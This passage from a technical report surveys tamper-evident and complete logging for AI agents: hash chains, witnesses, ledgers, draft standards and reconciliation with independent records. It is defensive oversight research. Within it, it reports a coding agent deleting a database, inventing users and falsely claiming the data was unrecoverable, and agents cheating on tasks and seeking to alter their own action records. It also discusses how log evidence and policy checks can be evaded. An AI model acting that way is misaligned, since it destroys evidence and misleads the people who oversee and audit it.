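If there are n witnesses and a reader requires k signatures, two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, three witnesses would have to break the rules by signing both checkpoints for the firm to get them accepted. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. However, requiring four signatures means the log can get its checkpoints accepted with one witness offline but not with two.

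A witness sees only hashes, so even a competitor could serve as one without learning what the agents did. For the same reason, a witness cannot tell whether a record was true when the harness wrote it.

Two logging machines can also keep evidence of each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that they exchange their latest links and that each record the other's link in its own log. For example, an email agent's harness could attach its latest link to every message it passes to the mail gateway, which would log the link. If an intruder who controlled only the harness then rewrote its log, the log would no longer match the links the gateway had recorded. This gives little protection against the firm itself if it runs both machines.

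### Write-once storage and public ledgers

Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disk or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

Many products now imitate write-once disks in software. Crosby and Wallach note in their slides that the security of these products depends on their working correctly. But anyone can check a Merkle proof without trusting the log's keeper. The two methods work well together because once a branch of Crosby and Wallach's tree is full, its hash never changes, so the program can write the hash to write-once storage immediately.

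Another option, called anchoring, is to put checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules. Everyone can look up the same entry, and it remains there even if the operator goes out of business.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) rates the cost per event as medium for anchoring, low for a public Merkle-tree log or a timestamping authority, and negligible for a signed summary. The table below covers a slightly different set of methods.

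| Method | What a reader must trust | Main cost | When protection starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with one outside party | That party keeps the checkpoint and does not collude with the operator | A short message per checkpoint | When the checkpoint arrives |
| Merkle-tree log with witnesses | Too few witnesses collude to approve two versions | Finding and running the witnesses | When enough witnesses have signed |
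| Write-once storage | The product works and its administrators cannot bypass it | Storing every record for the full period, including mistakes | As soon as the storage accepts the record |
| Public ledger | The ledger stays available and its history does not change | A fee per anchor | When the ledger has confirmed the anchor |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a public log or a timestamping authority cheaper and simpler than anchoring the log in a ledger. Anchoring is worth the fee when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both accept. Companies whose agents deal with each other regularly can name an intermediary in their contract, so anchoring is more useful for disputes between strangers.

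### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that combines most of these methods. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes a record of each one, with fields for the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. The record can also show which documents and software versions were involved and which agent delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning differs between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

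The recorder protects these records in four steps:

1. It puts the hash of the previous record into each new one.
2. After a set number of records, 100 in the main tests, it builds a Merkle tree over them.
3. It hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous batch, so that a missing batch would break the sequence.
4. It writes the new 32-byte result to a public ledger, with a reference to the previous one.

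The recorder stores the contents of the tool calls outside the ledger. It can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive keys for only those three.

The researchers measured the overhead by adding one layer at a time. They generated 10,000 artificial events per run and repeated the test 30 times on one Apple computer.

| Configuration | Median time per record | Time within which 99% of records finished | Storage per record |
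|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 30.7 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| New record format without hashes | 6.0 microseconds | 10.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 76.8 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| With signed ledger entries | 47.6 microseconds | 30.0 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

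The paper gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that includes the 20 that plain logging already took, so the system adds closer to 27. Either figure is far shorter than a tool call that has to wait for a disk or a website. The occasional delays of 30 milliseconds come from preparing a ledger entry at the end of each batch. They do not include the wait for the ledger's response, which the agent could avoid if the recorder sent entries in the background. In a small check with 38 events from real runs of SWE-agent, the full system took about 14 microseconds longer than plain logging.

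To estimate the fees, the researchers sent 100 entries to a test ledger, measured the processing each one required and applied assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more and leave records unprotected for less time:

unprotected period = records per batch × average time between records

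At one record a second, batches of 100 leave a window of 100 seconds. Batches of 10 reduce it to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. An email agent that acts 20 times an hour would take five hours to fill a batch of 100, so its operator should also anchor at fixed times, even if the batch isn't full.

The researchers then tampered with records at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last record, which had no successor. With Merkle trees, the recorder detected all ten. The simulated attacker evidently did not rebuild the later links, because the chain alone would then have revealed nothing. The rates therefore don't measure protection against a keeper who rebuilds the log, which comes from the anchors. Only the configuration with anchors exposed a second version of the log. The researchers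 did not test a competing system, such as one that uses a timestamping authority.

The record format also made searches more accurate. In one test, a text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the structured field, which did not depend on the hashes or the ledger, returned only the right record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. The recorder protects the events it receives, but an action that bypasses it leaves no record, and the log alone cannot show that an event is missing from a batch. They propose running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but they have not built it. An operator can also delay anchoring, so an outside party has to watch for late entries. If the operator loses the stored contents, the ledger shows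 only that a log once existed.

### Draft standards for agent logs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has finished a general framework that could support agent logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework, called SCITT, which became a proposed standard in June 2026. In SCITT, one party signs a statement, and a separate transparency service adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. The framework is for supply chains in general, so it does not define what an agent's record should contain.

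Many people have proposed formats to fill that gap, but none is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a status page with entries up to 21 November 2026, lists 39 related drafts. Fifteen mention agents in their titles, one of which is a notice that its author has abandoned the proposal. All 15 have the status "I-D Exists", which means only that someone has submitted the document.

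Sharif's format is a separate individual draft. Its August 2026 version recommends that, at higher trust levels, a component independent of the agent write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit anything. This is reasonable if the concern is that the agent might omit records, but not if the operator runs the component and wants to hide something.

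The same version requires a harness to record a refusal before the refused action could have run, because a record written afterwards does not prove that anything blocked the action. The harness must also mark each record as written before, during or after the action. That label is only as reliable as the harness, unless an outside timestamp supports it.

In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) assigns the log to a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. In the April version, the operator signs a record of each consequential action, such as a payment, and submits it within 300 seconds of capturing it. The custodian rejects any record whose link or sequence number does not fit the hash chain, and issues a receipt for each record it accepts. Emirdag also requires write-once storage, arguing that neither a hash chain nor the custodian's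 rules are enough alone.

Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and the custodian could collude to invent or suppress records, and calls this the fundamental limit of any system with two parties. Witnesses would make collusion harder. The April version also uses a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree, so a reader needs every link between two receipts to check that they belong to the same log, and otherwise has to trust the custodian.

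*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a system in which the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part of an interaction, and shared identifiers connect the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the record store separate from the agent because the agent's operator could later deny what the agent's own log shows. They also allow operators to run their own stores, but say that this requires more trust in the operator. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) registers a chain of signed receipts with a transparency service to expose conflicting versions of the chain and receipts missing from the end.

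| Draft | Latest version | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 19 August 2026 | Not fixed, though the draft recommends a separate store for session hashes |
| Emirdag | 12 October 2026 | An independent custodian |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | A separate store or the operators' own stores, with an optional transparency log |
| Toraman | 14 August 2026 | A transparency service for registered receipts |

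All four could change substantially or expire. An operator does not have to wait for them, because a signed checkpoint sent to an outside party works with any log format.

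## Checking completeness against a record kept by someone else

Hash chains and checkpoints protect only the entries a harness wrote, so a log with perfect integrity can still be incomplete. To find events the harness never logged, an investigator needs a separate record of the same activity, kept by a component or organisation outside the audited party's control.

### One log, two histories

Zhao proves this for claims such as "a person approved every external email the agent sent in March". The proof uses a simple model:

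- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave actions out but never records one that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot change their records.
- An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

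March could have gone two ways. In the first version, the agent sent emails A and B, and a person approved both. In the second, it also sent a third email, C, which nobody approved, and its log omits C. The log is the same in both versions, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints make no difference, because they would also be the same in both versions.

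The argument applies to any log, however clean it looks, because the audited party could have left out a violation. Its own records therefore can't support a claim that it always complied.

Refuting the claim that the agent sent no unauthorized email in March takes much less evidence than supporting it. The claim is false if authenticated records show that the agent sent even one email for which the authorization server's complete log contains no permission. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have revealed any violation. The email gateway's log may not be enough, because an email that bypassed the gateway would not appear in it.

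This standard is strict, since a single conceivable hidden violation rules out support. A customer might reasonably accept less, such as a year in which the agent's log always agreed with the gateway's. But the customer would then be assuming that the agent had not used some other route, and could not check this from either log. The model also assumes that the audited party never invents entries. That assumption is less safe, because a harness can add false statements to its own log.

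### The March emails

Zhao illustrates these verdicts with a constructed case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve in advance a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

| Evidence | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The approval setting | The agent's configuration requires approval, but a configuration does not record emails | The March claim is undecidable |
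| The email of 4 March | The agent's log, the server and the gateway agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server has a person's approval | This email complied |
| The email of 6 March | The agent's log has a confirmation click and the gateway has the delivery, but the server's complete log has no permission | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is false |
| An email from the hour of the lost server log | No surviving record contains a permission | Undecidable for this email |
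| A fourth email, missing from the signed agent log | The gateway has the delivery, and the server has no matching permission | Undecidable for this email |

The auditor cannot find a permission for the email of 6 March or for the one from the lost hour. The verdicts differ because the server's log is complete only for the first email, and a missing permission proves that nobody granted one only if the log is complete.

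If a person sent the fourth email from the agent's account, the policy for agents would not apply to it. Zhao suggests checking whether the gateway logged which program sent it. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses would avoid the problem in future.

If the agent had never sent the email of 6 March, an auditor would still have to match every March delivery to a permission to support the claim. The auditor could not match the email from the lost hour, so without another copy of the server's log, the claim for the whole month would remain undecidable. Zhao recommends that auditors always name the record that would have settled an undecidable question, so the operator knows what to keep next time.

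Zhao did not test the method on a real deployment. A proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some records and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### How well readers detect a false record

Dai and colleagues' Hearsay benchmark measured what auditors can learn from the records that real agent software writes. They first had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None of the frameworks had a second writer for its records. Models from two companies scored the code separately and agreed on this result. People rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

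The researchers then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. They ran each task twice on each harness, for a total of 140 runs, and limited each run to seven minutes.

Three language models read the transcripts and answered questions about the runs. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the fault in the code in 91% of runs when it had the transcript, but in only 17% when it had just the final code. However, all three models overrated their evidence. They described 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as corroborated, while only 41% to 69% met the researchers' rule. Even under that rule, tool output recorded by the harness itself counted toward corroboration. Only 16% to 22% of the cited passages came from text that the harness had not written.

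To test whether readers could spot a false record, the researchers prepared 115 pairs, each made up of an original record and a copy with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. Twenty people also took part, and each copy was judged by three of them.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
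| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| People, by majority | 36.5% | 9.6% |

At these rates, most alarms would be false in practice, because most records are probably unaltered. If 100 of 10,000 records were false, Gemini would flag about 85 of them along with 4,100 good ones, so 2% of its alarms would be right. Claude would flag about 49 of them along with 515 good ones, so roughly 9% of its alarms would be right.

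Missing entries were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a missing entry, barely more than the 20% of originals it wrongly flagged. People flagged 35% of the records with a missing entry.

Readers did no better when the harness left an entry out as it ran. The researchers gave two of the models the 28 false aider records that had passed hash-chain verification and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but it also rejected 5 of 13 honest ones. It rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence, which reported that every test had passed although the record contained no output from any such test. Unlike a false addition, which can conflict with the entries around it, an omission may leave nothing odd to notice.

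### What an outside ledger found

Dai and colleagues then added a second recorder, which they call a ledger, at two points that a harness has to use. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the transcript. Entries only in the ledger were possible omissions from the transcript, and entries only in the transcript were possible inventions or rewrites.

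The researchers wrote the comparison rules using the main set of runs. They then ran the harnesses with models from two other companies and made altered copies of the new records.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

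The single false alarm in the first row is not a fair estimate of the false alarm rate, because the researchers added exemptions after reading the records they were testing. They needed exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes between them and the model. With only the exemptions named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. To avoid the same problem in the second row, the researchers committed to every rule before those runs.

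The third row includes eight omissions from opencode, one of the harnesses. The researchers' preregistered scoring script found only three of them because it could not read opencode's exported database properly. The researchers found all eight after decoding the database.

The lack of false alarms could have come from rules too loose to detect anything, so the researchers also compared unaltered records with the ledgers of the wrong runs. The program flagged all 199 mismatched pairs. If the runs were independent, finding no false alarms in 140 records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. One team ran all the tasks, which were short, so a busy company might see more false alarms.

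The researchers also found the omissions in unmodified SWE-agent through this comparison. In the 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved transcripts. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they arrived together in one reply and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. The other two remain unexplained. The missing calls occurred in 19 runs, but the program flagged only 15 of those runs because of the thresholds the researchers had set. They did not count these flags as false alarms, because the transcripts were incomplete.

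How often this happened depended on the model. By the researchers' count, SWE-agent's transcript would have misled a reader in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Switching to a new model can therefore make a log less complete even if the logging software stays the same.

Nian and colleagues measure this kind of completeness with an action coverage rate:

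coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions

If every attempted tool call counts as an action, SWE-agent's rate in the GPT-5.5 runs was 375 ÷ 412, or 91%. Nobody could have calculated that from SWE-agent's transcripts alone, because the 412 came from the ledger.

Recording at two points helped detect a harness that gave the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers modified a harness to replace the output of a failed test with a pass before it reached the model or the transcript. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false output as the transcript. However, the ledger had separately recorded each test program's exit code, a number returned to the operating system that indicates whether the program succeeded. The codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

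One of the two alterations missed in the second row changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the traffic log had no copy to compare it with. The exit code could have revealed the change, but this comparison did not use it.

### Reconciling two records

Companies can apply the same method, usually called reconciliation, to any two logs of the same events. Financial auditors already do something similar when they trace confirmations from a company's customers into its accounts. For an email agent, the steps are:

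1. Choose the accounts, the period and the type of email. List any known harmless differences between the logs before reading the records.
2. Check the gateway's log for gaps, using its sequence numbers and heartbeats. If an hour is missing, treat the agent's log for that hour as unverified.
3. Match entries by a message identifier that both logs contain. Pair each entry with at most one entry in the other log, then compare the recipient and the attachment's hash.
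4. List the gateway entries without a partner, which may be missing from the agent's log. Then list the agent's entries without a partner, which may describe emails that never went out.
5. Set aside recent entries until the other log has had time to catch up.
6. Classify the remaining differences and have someone investigate each one.

In this invented example, the operator compares the logs at noon and allows two hours for late entries.

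| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:05 | 09:05, with the same details | The entries match |
| 2 | 09:20 | None | The send failed, the email took another route, the gateway lost its entry, or the agent's entry is false |
| 3 | None | 09:40 | The agent's log lacks an entry, or a person used the account |
| 4 | 09:50 | 09:50, with a different attachment hash | Someone changed an entry, or a virus scanner changed the attachment |
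| 5 | 10:00 | 10:00 and 10:01, with the same identifier | The harness retried after a slow reply, or the gateway logged one delivery twice |
| 6 | 11:50 | None | It is too early to tell, so check again after 13:50 |

Both logs contain five entries, so comparing the totals would not have shown a discrepancy. The operator would also have missed email 3 by only checking each entry in the agent's log against the other log.

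The operator should use past delays to decide how long to wait for late entries. If 99.9% of gateway entries arrive within two hours and the agent sends 1,000 emails a day, about one entry a day will arrive later than that. The operator should check unmatched entries again the next day before treating them as evidence of a fault. Emails sent around midnight can fall on different dates in the two logs, so the search of the second log should extend slightly beyond the period being checked.

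If the logs share no identifier, the operator can match entries by recipient, attachment hash and time, allowing for error in both clocks. The operator may then be unable to distinguish two identical emails sent seconds apart, but one-to-one matching would still show that an entry is missing.

Tests by Dai and colleagues show why one-to-one matching matters. Their standard check only tested whether each piece of text in the transcript appeared somewhere in the ledger. They gave a language model the rules and had it try to insert one false entry into each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 attempts that used new text but none of the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence in the wrong place. A stricter version normally let each ledger entry match only one transcript entry, and none of the 50 attempts in the second round succeeded against it. The stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered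 records from the harness cline, while the standard check flagged none.

The comparison found harmless differences in 6 of 28 unaltered cline records because cline stores long files in shortened form. An operator can exempt such cases, but the exemption should depend on the type of entry and never on its wording, because a forger could copy the wording. Each exemption can also hide tampering. In another cline record, the exemption for shortened outputs hid a test result that the researchers had changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED".

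Having a language model read both logs is a poor substitute for matching them. In Dai and colleagues' main runs, giving the model readers the ledger as well as the transcript changed how often they identified the fault by two percentage points or less. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped the models spot alterations.

### Actions that bypass the second writer

A mail gateway cannot record a file the agent deletes or a message the agent sends through another service. An operator has to choose separate record-keepers that cover the actions of interest, then find out which ways of acting they miss.

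An agent's own log often records only its direct actions, so if the agent runs a script, the log may contain the command but not what the script did. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. *AgentSight* (2025) also records at the operating system and the network, partly because these change more slowly than agent frameworks. Both describe this coverage as complete at the level of the operating system, which is true only while the recorder keeps up with the activity. Most of the recorders that Houssel and colleagues tested under heavy load failed to keep up.

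System records can also be hard to match to an agent's log. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), a process ID does not show whether a running program belongs to the main agent, a helper agent or unrelated software running at the same time. Investigators can mistake a guess about that link for an observation. *ExecWeave* therefore keeps what the agent reported separate from what the system recorded.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recording at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each point numbers its own records, but the numbering covers only those five channels. Before the system starts, the operator publishes a signed list of the channels it records and the known ones it does not. An investigator can then tell a record that went missing from one that nobody planned to keep. The design is untested, and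 its overhead at full scale is unknown.

Blocking unrecorded routes is more reliable than listing them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar restriction for online services. A separate component signs every call that requires the agent's credentials and records it at the same time, and the agent cannot use those services without this component. The component relies on the harness to report actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file, and labels them as reported by the harness.

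Strict confinement can be impractical for an agent that has to browse the open web or use many services. The operator can still apply it to the actions that matter most, such as payments and external email, and claim complete records only for those actions.

### When the second writer fails or colludes

A second writer can lose records too. If it loses its record of an approval, a compliant email looks like a violation.

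Two incomplete logs are still much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails, its log loses 2% of the entries and the gateway's log loses 1%. On average, 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 emails would be missing from both logs, and reconciliation could find those missing from only one. But if one outage stopped both logs while the agent sent 100 emails, all 100 would be missing from both, and reconciliation would show no difference for that period.

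Two records can share a weakness that is easy to overlook. In one of Dai and colleagues' runs, a transcript contained 4.5 million null characters and crashed both parts of the ledger. The researchers rebuilt the lost portion from the transcript on disk, so that portion is no longer independent evidence about the transcript. Separate machines, software and message queues reduce the risk that both records fail together.

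The risk of collusion depends mainly on who controls the two log writers. If one department of a company runs the agent and another runs the gateway, comparing their logs can catch a mistake or a dishonest employee in the first department. It gives outsiders little protection against the company itself, because management could order both departments to change their logs. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no system can prevent this within one organisation, and they require records from separate organisations before an investigator names the person or company responsible.

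A model provider can keep the outside record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all of those matched. Operators who want to rely on a provider should check what it stores and for how long. The provider's copies would also be weak evidence in a dispute about its own model.

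In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) spreads record-keeping across the services that an agent calls. Each service signs a receipt and sends it to a public log, so nobody who controls only the agent can forge one. A service could still collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt, but if the action involved several services, missing receipts from the others would be suspicious.

The public log can also leave receipts out of its answer. If it holds 20 receipts for an agent and returns only 10, each of the 10 still passes every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, sending receipts to several logs, or requiring the log to sign a statement that its answer is complete. The last option exposes a false answer only if someone later finds a missing receipt. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the protocol as of May 2026, and services have little reason to, because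 they would do the work while the agent's owner got the benefit.

### Holding sensitive data twice

A second record gives intruders another place to look for private data. Dai and colleagues' ledger stores the full text of model requests and replies, which may include customers' documents. The information the ledger needs takes up 1.08 times as much space as the transcripts, but the prototype used 2.78 times as much because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. Most companies can easily afford the storage, so protecting a second copy of the data is the greater burden.

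Many checks don't need the full text. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed for the decision. For the March claim, these are the sender, the recipient, the time, the attachment's hash and the permission's ID.

However, a minimal record can show that an entry is missing without showing what it contained. If the agent's log omits an email and the gateway stored only the attachment's hash, investigators know that a file left the firm but may not know which one. They can hash files on the firm's servers and look for a match, but this fails if the agent created the file and then deleted it.

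Hashes also give weak protection to short or predictable data. Anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for matches in the log. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, because nobody can compute the hash without it. However, an auditor can then match entries between the two logs only if both use the same key.

Each of Figuera's receipts contains hashes of the request and the result, and only the agent's owner can decrypt it. A receipt takes up 467 bytes however large the request was. Outsiders can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same authorization, so they may learn how often an agent uses a service. An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read any past receipts.

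Operators can also keep the content for less time than the hashes. Sardianos and colleagues suggest publishing hashes continuously, keeping them for years, and disclosing the content only under legal process.

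## How adversaries change the requirements

A log that has lost 1% of its entries by chance is still good evidence, but if someone chose which entries to remove, it may be worthless. Suppose a log of 10,000 records includes 20 that each describe a different harmful action. If a fault destroys 1% of the records at random, there is an 82% chance that all 20 survive. Someone who can choose which records to delete could hide every harmful action by removing only those 20, or 0.2% of the log.

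### Random and selective loss

Average loss rates therefore give no assurance against an adversary. Even if 99.9% of a day's 10,000 records were guaranteed to survive, an adversary could still remove ten of the 20. Alerts on falling volume would not help, because the daily count typically varies by about 100. Sequence numbers would reveal the gaps if the adversary could not renumber the records, but in a log that regularly loses 100 records a day, 20 more gaps may attract little attention. Reducing accidental losses makes deliberate ones easier to notice, because staff then have time to investigate every gap.

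Extra copies protect records less against an adversary than against accidental loss. Two copies that fail independently rarely lose the same record, but an adversary with deletion rights over both can remove the same records from each. The number of copies therefore matters less than the number of people or organisations that would have to cooperate to destroy them all.

Random audits need a strict rule about missing records for the same reason. An auditor who draws 5% of the 10,000 records has about a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 20 harmful ones. If the auditor accepts the operator's claim that a chosen record was lost and moves on, that chance could fall to zero. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to draw such samples fairly, and counts a missing selected item as a failure. This rule penalizes honest operators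 with unreliable storage. If 1% of the records had disappeared by accident, a sample of 500 would include about five of them. The rule also doesn't detect records that the operator left out before the draw, which only outside evidence can reveal.

### Five adversaries

| Adversary | What it can reach | Main protection | What stays exposed | Whom a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | The machine or account it has taken over, often including the local log | Immediate copying to storage that the account cannot change | Records not yet copied, and anything the machine writes after the takeover | The administrators of that storage |
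| Insider with storage rights | All stored records, often including backups | Checkpoints held outside the firm, and a second copy under different administrators | Records written since the last checkpoint | The holder of the checkpoints, and at least one group of administrators |
| Operator with a reason to misreport | The harness, the log, the clocks and the staff | Records and checkpoints kept by other organisations | Events that only the operator could record | Those other organisations |
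| The logged AI agent | Whatever its tools and credentials allow | A recorder outside the agent's environment, with its own credentials | Actions that bypass the recorder | The operator and the recorder's software |
| Outsider who floods the log or plants misleading text | The volume of records, and any field that copies emails, web pages or tool results | Limits for each source, and readers that treat logged text as data | Real incidents at the flooded source, and plausible false statements | The software that labels where each text came from |

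The categories can overlap. An intruder who steals a storage administrator's password, or an agent that has it, can do everything the insider can, so a firm should plan around what each account can do rather than who is supposed to use it.

Fixing one problem can also move the risk elsewhere. Copying every record to central storage protects the records from an intruder on the agent's machine, but gives the storage administrators control over all the evidence. Checkpoints held outside the firm guard against tampering by the administrators, but not against an operator that falsifies records before making the checkpoint.

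### Separate rights to write, read and delete

The principle of least privilege holds that an account should have only the rights it needs for its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as well established and applies it to agents' access to tools. It should also apply to log storage, where a firm could divide the rights as follows.

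| Account | Add records | Read records | Delete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness or separate recorder | Yes | No | No |
| Monitor | Only its verdicts, in a log of its own | Yes | No |
| Investigator | No, with notes kept in a separate file | Only for the case in hand | No |
| Retention program | Only a note of each deletion | Only the dates | Only records past their expiry date |

Someone who steals the harness's credentials can add false records but cannot remove true ones. Someone who steals the investigator's credentials can leak records, a serious privacy breach, but the evidence stays intact. The retention program is the weak point, because anyone who can shorten the retention period or move the storage system's clock forward can make it delete everything. Both changes should require two people and take effect only after a delay, so that others have time to object.

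Some harnesses have to read their earlier transcripts to resume a task. They can read a working copy on the agent's machine, while investigators rely on the copy in protected storage.

Shared credentials undermine any such division. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of an agent that shares an access token with two other automations. When the agent is retired, nobody can say which of the token's permissions belonged to it. If someone used that token to delete log records, investigators would likewise struggle to tell which program was responsible. The piece recommends short-lived credentials that permit only one action, where the system allows them.

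Telling an agent in writing not to do something is less reliable than withholding the permission to do it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts how an investor building software with a coding agent from the company Replit wrote key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives from the database and added about 4,000 invented users. It also falsely told the investor that the data could not be recovered. The deleted records were business data, but an agent with the same permissions over a log could have destroyed evidence just as easily. Storage that keeps deleted records for a fixed period, which nobody can shorten alone, limits the damage from deleting either business data or logs.

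### Recording outside the agent's reach

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that AI agents in some evaluations have shown interest in altering the records of their own actions, so an operator should not rely on a record that the agent can change. An agent's own account of its conduct is also unreliable. The study kept its record of every action outside the agents' environment, so what the agents did could be compared with what they reported. Of the cases where each model cheated on a task, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict with its instructions in 84% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none.

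The best place to record an action is usually where the system decides whether to allow it. Complete mediation, a second old principle, requires a system to check every attempt to use a resource when the attempt is made. Surapani and colleagues apply this to each tool call, because the model that chooses an action and the software that holds the credentials can be separate.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* similarly argues that a policy layer, rather than the model's reasoning, should make and record each authorization decision. The record should include the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. Refusals should also be recorded. If an agent is refused access to a file six times and then obtains the same data through a permitted tool, it may have found a way round the policy, but a log of successful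 calls would show only an ordinary request.

The policy layer can record only the tool calls that the operator has routed through it. A list of the routes to cover can quickly go out of date because developers keep creating new tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

### The interval before protection

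A record is vulnerable from the moment software writes it until it reaches a place where the adversary cannot change it. How long that takes depends on the adversary. Suppose a harness logs an email at 14:03:20.0 and sends its records to a separate collector once a second. The collector sends a checkpoint to an outside party every ten minutes.

| Time | What happens | Who can no longer change the record unnoticed |
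|---|---|---|
| 14:03:20.0 | The harness writes the record | Nobody is excluded yet |
| 14:03:21.2 | The collector stores it | Anyone who controls only the harness's machine |
| 14:10:00.0 | The outside party receives a checkpoint that covers it | The collector's administrators and the operator |

The number of exposed records is the rate at which the agent produces them multiplied by the interval. If the agent produces ten records a second, an intruder who takes over the harness's machine finds at most about 12 that have not reached the collector. A dishonest administrator of the collector can tamper with up to 6,000, because ten minutes can pass between checkpoints. A shorter interval stops the operator from changing a record after learning of a complaint, but not from falsifying it before the harness writes it.

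The interval between transfers matters most at the start of an intrusion. An intruder's first steps often leave traces before the intruder controls the log, and those traces may show how the break-in happened. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes after the first step to gain the rights to delete local records. A harness that sends records every second would have sent nearly all the records from those two minutes. A program that copies the log once an hour would have only a one in 30 chance of running in that time.

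Forward integrity would stop an intruder from rewriting older log entries on the machine but not from deleting them, so it cannot replace copying entries promptly to a collector. The intruder can also cut the connection to the collector, though missing heartbeats would reveal this.

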